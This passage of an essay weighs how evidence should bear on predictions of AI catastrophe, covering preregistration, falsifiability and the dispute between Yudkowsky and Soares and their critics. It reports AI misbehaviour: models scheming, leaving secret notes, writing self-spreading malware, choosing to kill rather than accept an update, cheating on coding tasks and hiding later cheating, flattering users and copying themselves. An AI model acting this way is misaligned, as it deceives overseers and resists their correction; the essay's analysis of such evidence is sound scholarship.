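However, Hitchcock and Sober do not think that prediction always adds something. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict new data. His score is the logarithm of the probability that the model's best-fitting version gives to the existing data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. If we can calculate this score for both theories, we do not need to know which scientist looked at the data first.

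John Maynard Keynes had gone further in 1921 and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought a theory proposed in advance was more credible only because its proposer usually had some independent reason for it. On this view, how well evidence supports a theory depends only on the relation between the theory, the evidence and background knowledge. Deborah Mayo gives an example of accommodation that seems faultless. A teacher calculates the average of a class's test scores and announces it. The claim is built entirely from the data, which could hardly support it better.

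Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. He objects to accommodation when someone uses evidence to fill in an adjustable part of a theory and then counts the same evidence in favour of the whole theory. A physicist who already accepts that light is a wave can work out the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern it makes after passing through two slits. The pattern supports that figure if light is a wave, but this use of it gives no reason to think that light is a wave.

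The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Dellsén describes a widely held middle position, that successful prediction is a sign of some other merit, such as a reliable method, but has no value of its own. On this view, an observer who could see all of a theory's merits directly could ignore its history.

### What carries over to AI

The merits of a theory about AI catastrophe are harder to see. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and the optimists' rival ones consist of ordinary sentences, with no parameters to count and no agreed measure of error, so Akaike's score does not apply. Overfitting is still a danger. To draw a testable prediction from such a theory, people need auxiliary assumptions about matters such as how capable today's systems are or whether a test was realistic. With few relevant observations and many assumptions to adjust, a defender can easily make a theory fit. Lipton's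 worry also applies, because a bad repair is hard to spot in a theory that was vague to begin with.

Maher's argument applies much more weakly to AI risk. Suppose we give someone a 10% chance of having a perfectly reliable method for forecasting AI, and assume they are otherwise guessing. If they get three predictions right that each had a 50% chance of being right by luck, we should raise that 10% to only 47%. Bolder predictions would count for more, as Mendeleev's did. But even a forecaster with an excellent record on AI milestones might have no special insight into human extinction.

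Maher's argument also concerns predictions, and an update condition is not a prediction. If the copying incident happens and the optimist moves to 5% as promised, that is not evidence of forecasting skill. The condition is useful because it records what the optimist thought the incident would mean before knowing whether that judgement would be convenient.

Such a record would be useful even if Keynes was right that only the relation between theory and evidence counts. When a theory is stated in ordinary words, the two sides disagree about what that relation is, so it helps to know what the theory's defenders thought it implied before they knew the result.

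### Preregistration

Preregistration is the scientific practice closest to stating an update condition. Before collecting data, researchers write down their hypotheses and how they will test them, and file the dated document in a public registry. Medical journals began to require registration of clinical trials in 2005, partly because companies had not been publishing unfavourable results. Psychologists widely adopted the practice in the following decade, after other researchers repeated experiments behind many well-known findings and did not get the same results.

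Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from passing off a search as a test. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some were likely to correlate by chance. A researcher who checks 20 unrelated pairs, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If the researcher then publishes only that pair, as though it had been the original hypothesis, readers can't tell how little it means unless they can check it against a dated plan.

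Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, show how this works in practice. They registered the prediction that people who learn the result of a psychology experiment will find it less surprising and more likely to hold up if repeated. They also registered their questionnaire, and they reported the one change they made, replacing sliders with five-point scales. They reported little evidence for their prediction. Researchers often depart from their plans less openly, and critics have other doubts about the practice, but here any reader can compare the plan with the result.

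An experiment on AI systems is easier to specify in advance than an AI agent's escape, because an experimenter has much more control than someone waiting for an event that may never happen. One proposal, from an online discussion of AI safety, is that experts on both sides commit themselves before such an experiment. Philip Tetlock, who scored experts' forecasts over many years, found that many of them claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. The proposal's author expects AI experts to do the same, so that after any experiment each side will say it was right all along.

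To prevent this, two experts who disagree, such as Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would find an experiment whose result they predict differently. A team from both sides would run it. The experts would bet publicly on the result and agree beforehand that the loser will concede. A mixed team would also help with a problem that Dellsén raises about prediction in general. People who have publicly predicted a result have a motive to manipulate the data that people who fit a theory to existing data lack.

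A bet, though, records only disagreement about what the result will be. If an optimist and a pessimist had both predicted that about a third of the models in Xudong Pan's tests would copy themselves, neither would have lost a bet, even if they disagreed about what that result meant. To record that disagreement, they would also have had to say beforehand what they would conclude if no models copied themselves, if a third did, and if all did. If both had said that none of these results would change their minds much, the organisers would have known not to expect this experiment to settle anything between them.

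### When the better analysis comes afterwards

Suppose the copying incident happens in 2028, and the optimist's promise to go to 5% is on record. An engineer who has never made a prediction about AI spends a month studying the agent's logs. She finds that it had misread a routine instruction to back up its files, and that it stopped as soon as the backup was complete. She concludes that the incident is hardly evidence of catastrophe.

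If the logs support what she says, we should believe her over the optimist's earlier figure, which was an average over every kind of copying. The fourth step still holds, because the record remains the better evidence of what the optimist's view implied about copying incidents in general. But that doesn't make the record the better guide to what this incident means.

Eddington's test of Einstein's theory involved a similar judgement. Observers photographed the 1919 eclipse from Sobral in Brazil and the island of Principe. Two sets of results supported Einstein, and a third, from Sobral, seemed to refute him. The astronomers discarded the third because they decided that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. They reached this explanation after seeing the result, but Mayo considers it legitimate because she thinks they had good evidence that the mirror was faulty. Robert Hudson disputes how good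 that evidence was. Both treat the question as whether the mirror was faulty, and answering that doesn't require a prediction made before the eclipse.

A change of view after an event can also reflect learning, not just bias. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which people learned some facts and then misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. The same people also became better at estimating new cases.

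A condition stated before the event deserves more weight when the later analysis is hard for other people to check. Anyone with access to the logs can check whether the agent stopped after the backup. A claim that the incident "was never the kind of thing that mattered" is much harder to check, because hindsight can distort that sort of judgement.

The engineer can also make her analysis easier to trust by predicting that agents of this type will stop copying themselves if someone rewords the backup instruction, and letting others test this. Maher's first subject only read back the 99 known results, but likewise had to predict the hundredth toss.

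## The charge that predictions of AI catastrophe cannot be tested

Stating in advance what event would change one's mind helps only if one's theory implies something about that event. Critics of the pessimists say the pessimists' theory implies nothing about any event short of catastrophe.

### Two versions of the charge

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described the fear that AI will kill everyone as unscientific. He asked, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how people would know when they were getting into a danger zone. He complained that pessimists mostly answered only that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen.

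A question may have an answer even if no one has given it. In his critical annotations of the essay, Alan Jacobs also objected that Andreessen treated Yudkowsky, an extreme case, as typical of AI's critics. But the question about the danger zone is a good one, even for people who share the fear.

In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues supplied an argument. They are the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that their critics expect this to destroy the world. Their target is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and their reasoning has roughly four steps:

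1. A prediction about superintelligence is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it.
2. A theory of how training shapes AI can have such evidence only if it makes testable predictions about systems that already exist.
3. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no such predictions, or they interpret it afterwards to fit whatever happened.
4. So the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable", and its prediction of extinction isn't credible.

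Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence first. For the third step, they point out that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way. Yet the two have consistently said that their theory was compatible with the new evidence. They may be reinterpreting their old claims, or the claims may always have been too vague to fail, but Barnett and colleagues think the result is the same. They compare the method to theology and contrast it with belief in a flat Earth, which they write is at least a mistake about observations.

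Their essay contains a second complaint that is hard to reconcile with this one. They write that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing so. If the theory does predict that, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. Both complaints can be right only if they apply to different readings of the theory. A bold reading predicts that present systems should already be plotting, while a cautious one predicts nothing about them. The critics then need to show that Yudkowsky and Soares once held the bold reading, or that the cautious one is worthless.

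### Six misbehaviours and two theories

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from present systems. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online material, they list six kinds of misbehaviour:

- In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- Nine out of ten models, in a scenario Anthropic invented, showed or acted out a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
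- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They write that these cases look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that every one of them is distinctly human, and observe that Hitler was a real person. They conclude that the list supports a "human drives" theory and so counts against the claim it was meant to support.

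Neither theory ruled out much beforehand. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, but they also refuse to, so a chatbot that did none of these things would have seemed human too. The theory of alien drives ruled out even less, because a strange enough drive could produce any behaviour, including behaviour that looks human. Popper had made the same complaint about Adler's theory. One reader who sympathised with the critics guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares would hold the same view if none of the six things had happened.

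Some of the failures were also of a kind already known. A commenter on a reposted copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay recalled a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Programmers knew long before the current dispute that a system may do what its training rewards without doing what its designers intended, so another example does little to support a theory of alien drives in particular.

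Other cases distinguish the two theories better. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled players of the video game Minecraft into a small box to protect them, and that conversations between chatbots can turn into strange gibberish. S.K., a contributor to the forum LessWrong, adds the ChatGPT model GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. Hardly any human does such things. Barnett and colleagues dismiss odd behaviour that people provoke with hostile inputs, because future systems may rarely receive such inputs, but nobody was attacking the model that built the boxes. These oddities count against the view that AI drives are simply human ones, though they don't show that the drives are dangerous.

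Proving that an AI's drives are alien or human-like may leave the risk largely unsettled. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith doubts that the drives are so alien, because developers first train these systems on vast amounts of human writing, which plausibly gives them human-like concepts of honesty and harm. But he also thinks an AI that follows instructions safely could have fairly alien motivations, provided nobody builds it to pursue long-term goals of its own to the extreme. One of the forum commenters, by contrast, feared that even a human who became superintelligent would probably bring disaster, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's.

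The six cases count against the view that it's easy to make AI reliably nice, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the AI companies. Barnett and colleagues expect faults to appear and engineers to correct them, so the cases don't count against their view.

### Falsifiable compared with what

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks testing always works this way, since evidence can only favour one theory over another. In an online argument he used a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. Someone warns that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and the dog will burn. Those predictions can be tested against the view that the fire will die down. But a person who agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive expects to see the same things as the person giving the warning until the very end.

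Kokotajlo believes AI pessimists made many testable predictions that conflicted with the views of people who thought human-level AI would not arrive in their lifetimes or would be a passive tool. They made few that conflicted with the views of people who also expected powerful AI agents but no catastrophe. He argues that these optimists' confidence is exactly as untestable as the pessimists'. He is frustrated that people who once denied such AI was coming now accept that it is and call the rest of the prediction unfalsifiable.

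His opponent in that argument thought that anyone who understands intelligence well enough to be 99% sure of doom should be able to predict something unusual that would happen before it. If someone predicted a giant explosion from an asteroid, the opponent argued, people would expect to be told where in the sky to look before they moved into bunkers. The opponent also thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, had wrongly expected AI to come from clever algorithms rather than computing power. Kokotajlo disputed this reading and credited algorithms with about half of the progress. But if the opponent was right, at least one of MIRI's claims could be tested, because it proved false.

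Martin Randall, another participant in these forums, later defended the ordinary definition of falsifiability, which involves no rival theory. He compared "Jesus will come again" with "Jesus will not come again". A return tomorrow would refute the second claim, but no number of days without one would refute the first, so a claim can be falsifiable even when its negation is not. Kokotajlo answered that if the first claim is true, there is some chance of a return tomorrow, so each day without one is slight evidence against the claim, and enough such days would come close to refuting it.

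Each is right by his own definition, but Kokotajlo's definition suits a dispute about credences better because it agrees with the averaging rule. The symmetry he points out doesn't make the two sides equally reasonable, though. When two theories predict the same observations, those observations don't change their relative odds, so anyone who is very confident in either theory needs some other justification.

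People who argue about AI in public seem to agree about much of what they can observe now. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. The guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Opposing sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. For example, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy agreed on the present state of the technology but not on how fast it would advance or whether people could recover from its failures. Guests may have reasons that they don't give on a podcast.

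### Claims that can come true but cannot fail

Randall also extracted predictions from a 2007 MIRI blog post, including that an AI can make money, be charismatic, send a ship to Mars, cure cancer and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The last of these came true in November 2026. Randall had already judged in 2025 that the predictions had aged very well, but he called them unfalsifiable. If that year's Claude had lacked charisma, some other AI could still have had it.

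Any claim that an AI can do something, with no date attached, works this way. One success proves it, but no number of failures refutes it, because its defender can always wait for the next model. The denial of such a claim can be refuted. For example, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would refute the claim that no AI will ever prove it. "AI could escape human control" has the same form as Randall's examples. It becomes possible to refute if someone adds a deadline, or says what kind of AI would escape and in what circumstances.

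### What quiet years show

Even without a deadline, a forecast of catastrophe usually implies something about timing. A pessimist might give AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, spread evenly over the next 24 years. After five years without one, 19/24 of the original 20% remains, or about 15.8%, and the 80% assigned to no catastrophe is unchanged. The pessimist's new credence is therefore 15.8 ÷ (15.8 + 80), or about 16.5%.

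Now suppose the pessimist thinks that AI is harmless until it passes some threshold of capability, and that everyone knows it hasn't yet. Five quiet years are then certain whether or not catastrophe comes later, so the likelihood ratio is one and the credence stays at 20%. The table also includes a pessimist who initially considers these two pictures equally likely.

| How the danger arises | Now | After 5 quiet years | After 12 | After 20 |
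|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 24 years | 20% | 16.5% | 11.1% | 4.0% |
| Only past a threshold not yet reached | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Either, with equal probability | 20% | 18.3% | 15.8% | 12.7% |

The lack of a catastrophe so far does not prove optimists right, but pessimists have to take it into account unless they think the danger starts only past some threshold. Even so, it would barely change the estimate of someone who was already very confident. A pessimist who put the chance of catastrophe at 95%, with the risk spread evenly over time, would still put it at about 94% after five years without one.

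If catastrophe requires AI to pass some threshold of capability, years without one don't count against the forecast unless AI has become more capable in that time. Suppose the pessimist who puts the risk at 20% thinks the fatal level, if there is one, is equally likely to lie in any of the next four large steps in AI's abilities. If AI takes the first step and nothing terrible happens, the pessimist should lower the estimate to 15.8%, and after a safe second step to 11.1%. A pessimist who says only that the threshold lies somewhere ahead never has to lower the estimate. This is why Andreessen's question about the danger zone matters, and some pessimists have tried to answer it by naming conditions.

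### Why good behaviour now might say little about later

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI is too weak to kill everyone, or to resist people who want to change its goals, until it crosses a threshold after which a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. They argue that people can test safety ideas only before this threshold, and that the ideas must then work the first time they are needed. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is falsifiable in Popper's sense because it would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence and humanity lived, but nobody can safely run that test.

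*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* grants that developers can make chatbots behave well for most users, but says that what matters is the mechanism behind the good behaviour and what that mechanism would make a superintelligence pursue. Developers train a chatbot over and over until it sounds friendly, so it would sound friendly whatever its drives were. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. S.K. similarly argues that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so the fact that none has tried tells us little.

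Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would justify suspicion of anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office could have many motives, from generosity to a plan to poison everybody, but we don't take the possibility of poisoning seriously without specific evidence of murderous intent. The analogy is imperfect because we already know a great deal about coworkers and how seldom they poison people, and because nobody has trained the coworker to hand out cookies. Still, it's fair to ask why friendly behaviour should count for almost nothing when misbehaviour counts for so much.

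It can be consistent to treat failures as stronger evidence than passes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI with good drives would pass 99% of a set of difficult tests and one with alien drives would pass 95%. Someone who starts at 50% should lower their probability of alien drives only to 49% after seeing one pass, but raise it to 83% after seeing one failure. But weak evidence accumulates, and after a hundred passes in a row, if each were independent of the others, the same person should be below 2%. Users have had far more than a hundred conversations with chatbots. So Yudkowsky and Soares need to show both that friendly behaviour is noisy evidence and that all those conversations share the limitation of having taken place before the threshold.

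One of the main disagreements is therefore whether there is a sharp threshold. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems, like a company such as Microsoft, are hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world. People would find and fix problems during this period, as they did between the early GPT models and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to dragons, which would roast their captors once fully grown, however fast they grew. Others on the forums add that even if the change is gradual, some AI will be the first with a real opportunity to overpower people. That seems right, but earlier practice could still be useful, because systems that can resist control in some circumstances would offer much better evidence than today's chatbots do.

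Some forum commenters instead reject the demand for early evidence, saying that a sound argument can justify concern without an experiment. If a person can work out a strategy for deceiving the people who train an AI, then a sufficiently capable AI could work it out too, even if no present model can. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but a much weaker reason to be nearly certain, because it doesn't show that an AI would want to use the strategy.

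Yudkowsky and Soares have also changed their views somewhat in response to an experiment. Researchers trained language models to write faulty code, and the models then also declared themselves Nazis. If bad behaviours occur together, perhaps good ones do as well, and training an AI to be good in one respect might improve it in others. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they call this a positive update, "albeit a minor one". But they apply the update to how useful weak AI will be and don't think the result matters much for superintelligence, because they doubt that the model's idea of goodness is accurate, or that an AI with that idea will be driven by it. The third step of the critics' argument is therefore too strong if it means that no result changes their views, but so far this one has changed their views on a less important question.

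### Whether any experiment could settle it

Perhaps the pessimists offer no decisive test because the subject doesn't allow one. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examined a claim they call the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", but took no position on whether it is true. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the weak version of the extinction-level law, virtually any goal someone might specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it to the extreme. An AI told to maximise the number of smiling humans, for instance, might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of them.

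A direct experiment is out of the question, and they point out that indirect ones typically require building powerful AI, which increases the danger if there is any. The alternative is a theoretical model. To show what a useful one needs, they imagine a dispute about whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. The model can leave out a lot, but not the Moon's movement. They then take a standard argument for extinction and work out what a model must contain to test it:

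- Things people care about, such as happiness or harm, must arise from simpler parts. A model in which the AI has one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying them.
- The AI must be able to take apart nearly anything in its surroundings and use it.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction. A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash does not qualify.
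- The AI must have some way around restrictions, such as manipulating other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using something its designers didn't know about.

The model must also be a serious attempt at accuracy. For rigorous proofs, experts must be able to work out the AI's best strategy in the model, as they can in some simple games. The real world meets every requirement except the last. Each of the other requirements makes a model harder to solve, so a model that met them all might be far too complicated for such proofs. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that AI-caused extinction might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

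If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the second step of the critics' argument fails as a general rule, because a true theory of catastrophe might have no safe and decisive test. But this helps cautious pessimists more than confident ones, because scientists who can't investigate a claim can't have established it either. The paper gives no reason to be 95% sure of catastrophe. The paper's argument also concerns an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, which may never exist. Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the problem into parts that researchers could study separately, with simpler models.

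### The dispute over human values

One such part is whether people can specify human values well enough for an AI to act on them. An argument about this shows how hard it can be to tell whether a theory has failed. In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnett asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should change their minds. GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and observe moral limits pretty well, which suggested that alignment, the task of getting AI to pursue what people intend, might be easier than they had thought.

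In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett addressed whether people could obtain a usable specification of human values. He wrote that MIRI's researchers had often described this as hard, partly because human values are so complex, and quoted a 2016 paper by Soares, which says that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". Barnett argued that GPT-4 was already good at extracting preferences from human data, and that it could tell people which outcomes were good about as reliably as an average person could. He said he was not accusing MIRI of having thought that AI would never understand human values, and he accepted that an AI might understand them without caring about them.

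Soares replied that he could only half see the argument. He tried to restate it using the example of a woman in labour who needs to get to hospital when the car has a flat tyre. In his version, if he had once expected that getting sensible answers from an AI would take great effort, GPT-4 would show that human values are easier to recover from data than he had thought. That would make alignment easier, but only the part that involves choosing a goal worth pursuing, which he put at less than a fifth of the problem. Barnett said this interpretation came closest to what he meant. But Soares denied that answering everyday questions had ever been the hard part of specifying values.

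Others disagreed about what the old writings implied. Some said that MIRI had never claimed it would be hard to build an AI with GPT-4's grasp of morality. They took the familiar example of an AI that maximises smiles to mean that goals that seem fine when an AI pursues them weakly go wrong when it pursues them very hard, and GPT-4 didn't test that claim. Another participant noted that Yudkowsky had traced human values to the genome, which is roughly a thousand times smaller than GPT-4. On that view, it was unsurprising that GPT-4 could represent those values, but it would be surprising if a model much smaller than the genome could.

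Barnett is right that anyone who expected it to be hard to get a reliable judge of ordinary moral questions should have become somewhat more optimistic. But the larger charge, that MIRI changed its position, is hard to prove from sentences like the one Soares wrote in 2016, because "safely" could mean that the answers are accurate, or that they stay accurate when a superintelligence searches for ways to exploit them. If Soares had said then what a language model would have to do to make him more hopeful, the participants would have had much less to argue about. Barnett conceded in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that GPT-4's good behaviour doesn't immediately imply that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align, though he still considered it significant evidence.

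### When each claim becomes testable

According to a Lawfare review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Evidence on these questions will arrive at different times, as will evidence on the pessimists' different claims.

| Claim | When people can test it | What would count against it |
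|---|---|---|
| Developers can't reliably remove unintended behaviour from AI systems | Now | New models that stop cheating and flattering, and that skilled attackers can't trick into breaking their rules |
| Good behaviour in weak systems won't carry over to stronger ones | Later, when AI can resist control in some circumstances | Systems that have real opportunities to resist but go on accepting correction |
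| A superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone | Only after someone builds one | Humanity's survival alongside it |

Evidence against the first two claims would weaken the case for the third without refuting it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from language models may not apply to a superintelligence, because it might rewrite itself or come from a new kind of algorithm. They may be right, but if they use this argument to dismiss every reassuring result, they can't also count the six misbehaviours as support for what they say about superintelligence.

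The charge of untestability is therefore a bigger problem for very high credences than for moderate ones. A pessimist who puts the risk at 20% can be quite unsure about the last row of the table, but one who puts it at 95% has to be nearly certain that the row is true, and must get most of that certainty from argument. An optimist who expects superintelligence soon and puts the risk at 0.1% has to be just as certain that the row is false, with no more direct evidence.

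## The charge that AI optimists keep raising the standard of proof

Pessimists have their own complaint about how the other side treats evidence. They say that optimists ask for proof of danger, and then ask for more whenever some arrives. The complaint has three parts:

- Many critics used to say that very powerful AI was not coming. They now say that it is coming but will be safe, and they don't count the earlier mistake against themselves.
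- Critics ask to see AI systems behave badly, and then dismiss each demonstration as contrived.
- Critics say there is no hard evidence of danger yet, but don't say what evidence would be hard enough.

### From "not coming" to "safe"

Even in Kokotajlo's unfriendly account, the critics claimed from the beginning both that human-level AI wasn't coming and that it wouldn't kill everyone if it did. But giving up the first claim should still have changed their estimate of the danger. Suppose a critic once thought powerful AI had a 5% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrived, a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 1%. If the critic now gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises to 18%. To stay at 1%, the critic must have cut the 20% to about 1.1%, and should be able to say what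 they learned about safety that justified the cut.

A critic who always thought powerful AI would be very safe has less to explain, but should still have raised their estimate of the risk. If they put the second figure at 1% all along, their estimate should have risen from 0.05% to 0.9%. That is also an eighteenfold rise, though someone who never wrote the numbers down might not notice it.

The charge also requires that the same person set both the earlier and the later standard. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio responds separately to different groups of sceptics. Some think human-level AI is impossible or centuries away, some think it is decades away, some expect it but doubt that AI will go much further, and some expect AI to be kind. A pessimist who argued with one group in 2020 and another in 2026 could easily mistake them for a single opponent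 who had swapped one objection for another.

Optimists were not the only ones to underestimate AI. Bengio, one of the best-known scientists now warning of catastrophe, admits that before ChatGPT he and most other AI researchers thought its abilities were decades away. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone, including himself, had expected too little. Some people have openly revised their forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models' weak ability to learn makes them less useful. Patel (2026) stands by that point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* but expects superintelligence by 2030.

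Optimists reply that being wrong about how capable AI would become doesn't necessarily mean being wrong about how dangerous it is. One participant in Kokotajlo's argument compared MIRI to physicists who were right about the Higgs boson but wrong about supersymmetry, which many of them expected to explain the boson's mass. MIRI could likewise be right that powerful AI would come soon but wrong about what it would do.

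This reply works for Barnett and colleagues, who expect powerful AI and base their optimism on engineering, but not for people who were calm mainly because they thought AI couldn't do much. Newport's case rests largely on the claim that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, so he would need a new argument if somebody built it. He might find a good one, since new evidence can rightly change which argument matters. For example, once people agree that powerful AI is coming, it makes sense for them to move on to debating whether it will be safe.

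### Yudkowsky's question

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, was very far off. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked them for the "least impressive accomplishment that you are very confident cannot be done" within two years.

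At first nobody answered. Then two panellists made tentative suggestions. One was that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other concerned Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", people know that "it" means the trophy. Programs were then getting 50 to 60% of these right, and the panellist felt quite confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% within two years.

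Yudkowsky cared more about the silence than the answers. Anything AI can't do within ten years it also can't do within two, so he reasoned that people who knew the limits of the next decade should have had some two-year predictions ready. He concluded that most confident claims that AGI was far off weren't based on any model of progress. He thought researchers were reporting how hard their work felt that year and saying what their colleagues would approve of.

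He also cited a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of it happening within 44 years. Others were asked the same question about every occupation, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that respondents couldn't estimate this. A commenter suggested instead that the second group may have given a later date to stay consistent with their earlier answers about particular occupations.

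The panel's silence is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky made it out to be. A sports fan can be certain that nobody will run a marathon in under an hour next year and still hesitate to name the slowest time that nobody will beat. Yudkowsky similarly asked the panel about the point where they were least sure. But a fan who knew anything about running would soon suggest a time, and most of the panel gave no answer.

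Yudkowsky wrote that no sign short of AGI itself would show for certain that AGI was ten, five or two years away. He accepted weaker signs, and changed some of his views when the program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go. Still, an optimist could fairly ask him in return to name the least impressive good behaviour that he is confident AI will not show in the next two years.

One commenter proposed regularly surveying AI researchers with questions like Yudkowsky's. Each researcher would name their own "fire alarm" for AGI, or something they were confident AI would not do within a set number of years, and the surveyors could follow up with them later. Another commenter wanted to ask how much warning each alarm would give.

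### Limits that sceptics named

The panellist who chose Winograd schemas was narrowly right. A paper from about six weeks after the conference reported scores of up to 70%. The best language models were still near that level in early 2019 and passed 90% later that year, after the two years had ended.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Everyone knows this, but LeCun believed that no text explains it. By early 2023, chatbots were correctly answering what would happen to the object. LeCun kept his general view. On the same podcast in March 2024, he argued that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text, and that text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works.

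He may be right about that, and one failed example does not refute a whole theory. But he had offered the table as something a model could not learn from text. When a model did learn it from text, he had reason to become somewhat less confident in the theory as well as to look for a harder example. Pessimists complain about sceptics who only replace the example.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, correctly predicted in December 2022 that GPT-4 would still be "a bull in a china shop", prone to foolish, unpredictable errors. When OpenAI released the model three months later, it acknowledged in its own report that GPT-4 still invented facts and made errors of reasoning. People can doubt AI's abilities without thinking it safe. Marcus, for example, signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

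His later claims are harder to score. *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* reports his view that language models don't understand "how things work in the world" well enough to handle open-ended tasks reliably. Its example is a map that OpenAI's agent drew in a demonstration, showing a route round 30 baseball stadiums with a stop in the Gulf of Mexico. The map was a real failure, but "reliably" could mean nine times in ten or 999 times in a thousand, and a sceptic who hasn't said which can keep calling the models unreliable for a long time.

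### Contrived tests and hard evidence

Optimists sometimes have a good reason to call a demonstration contrived. If a test would make almost any system misbehave, safe or dangerous, then failing it provides little evidence that a system is dangerous. Someone might reasonably think this about Anthropic's invented scenario in which a model could kill a person to avoid an update.

By the averaging rule, though, anyone who would learn nothing from a failure can't learn anything from a pass either. An optimist breaks this rule by dismissing a failure this year because the scenario is contrived, then citing better scores on the same scenario next year as a sign that AI is getting safer. Pessimists can ask such an optimist what a fair version of the test would look like.

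The word "contrived" also fits badly when AI agents misbehave outside tests, as some did in 2026. Some critics then objected to how people described the incidents. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) called the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but he still took the evidence seriously and found it worrying that agents had impersonated people. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) is subtitled "But they still pose risks."

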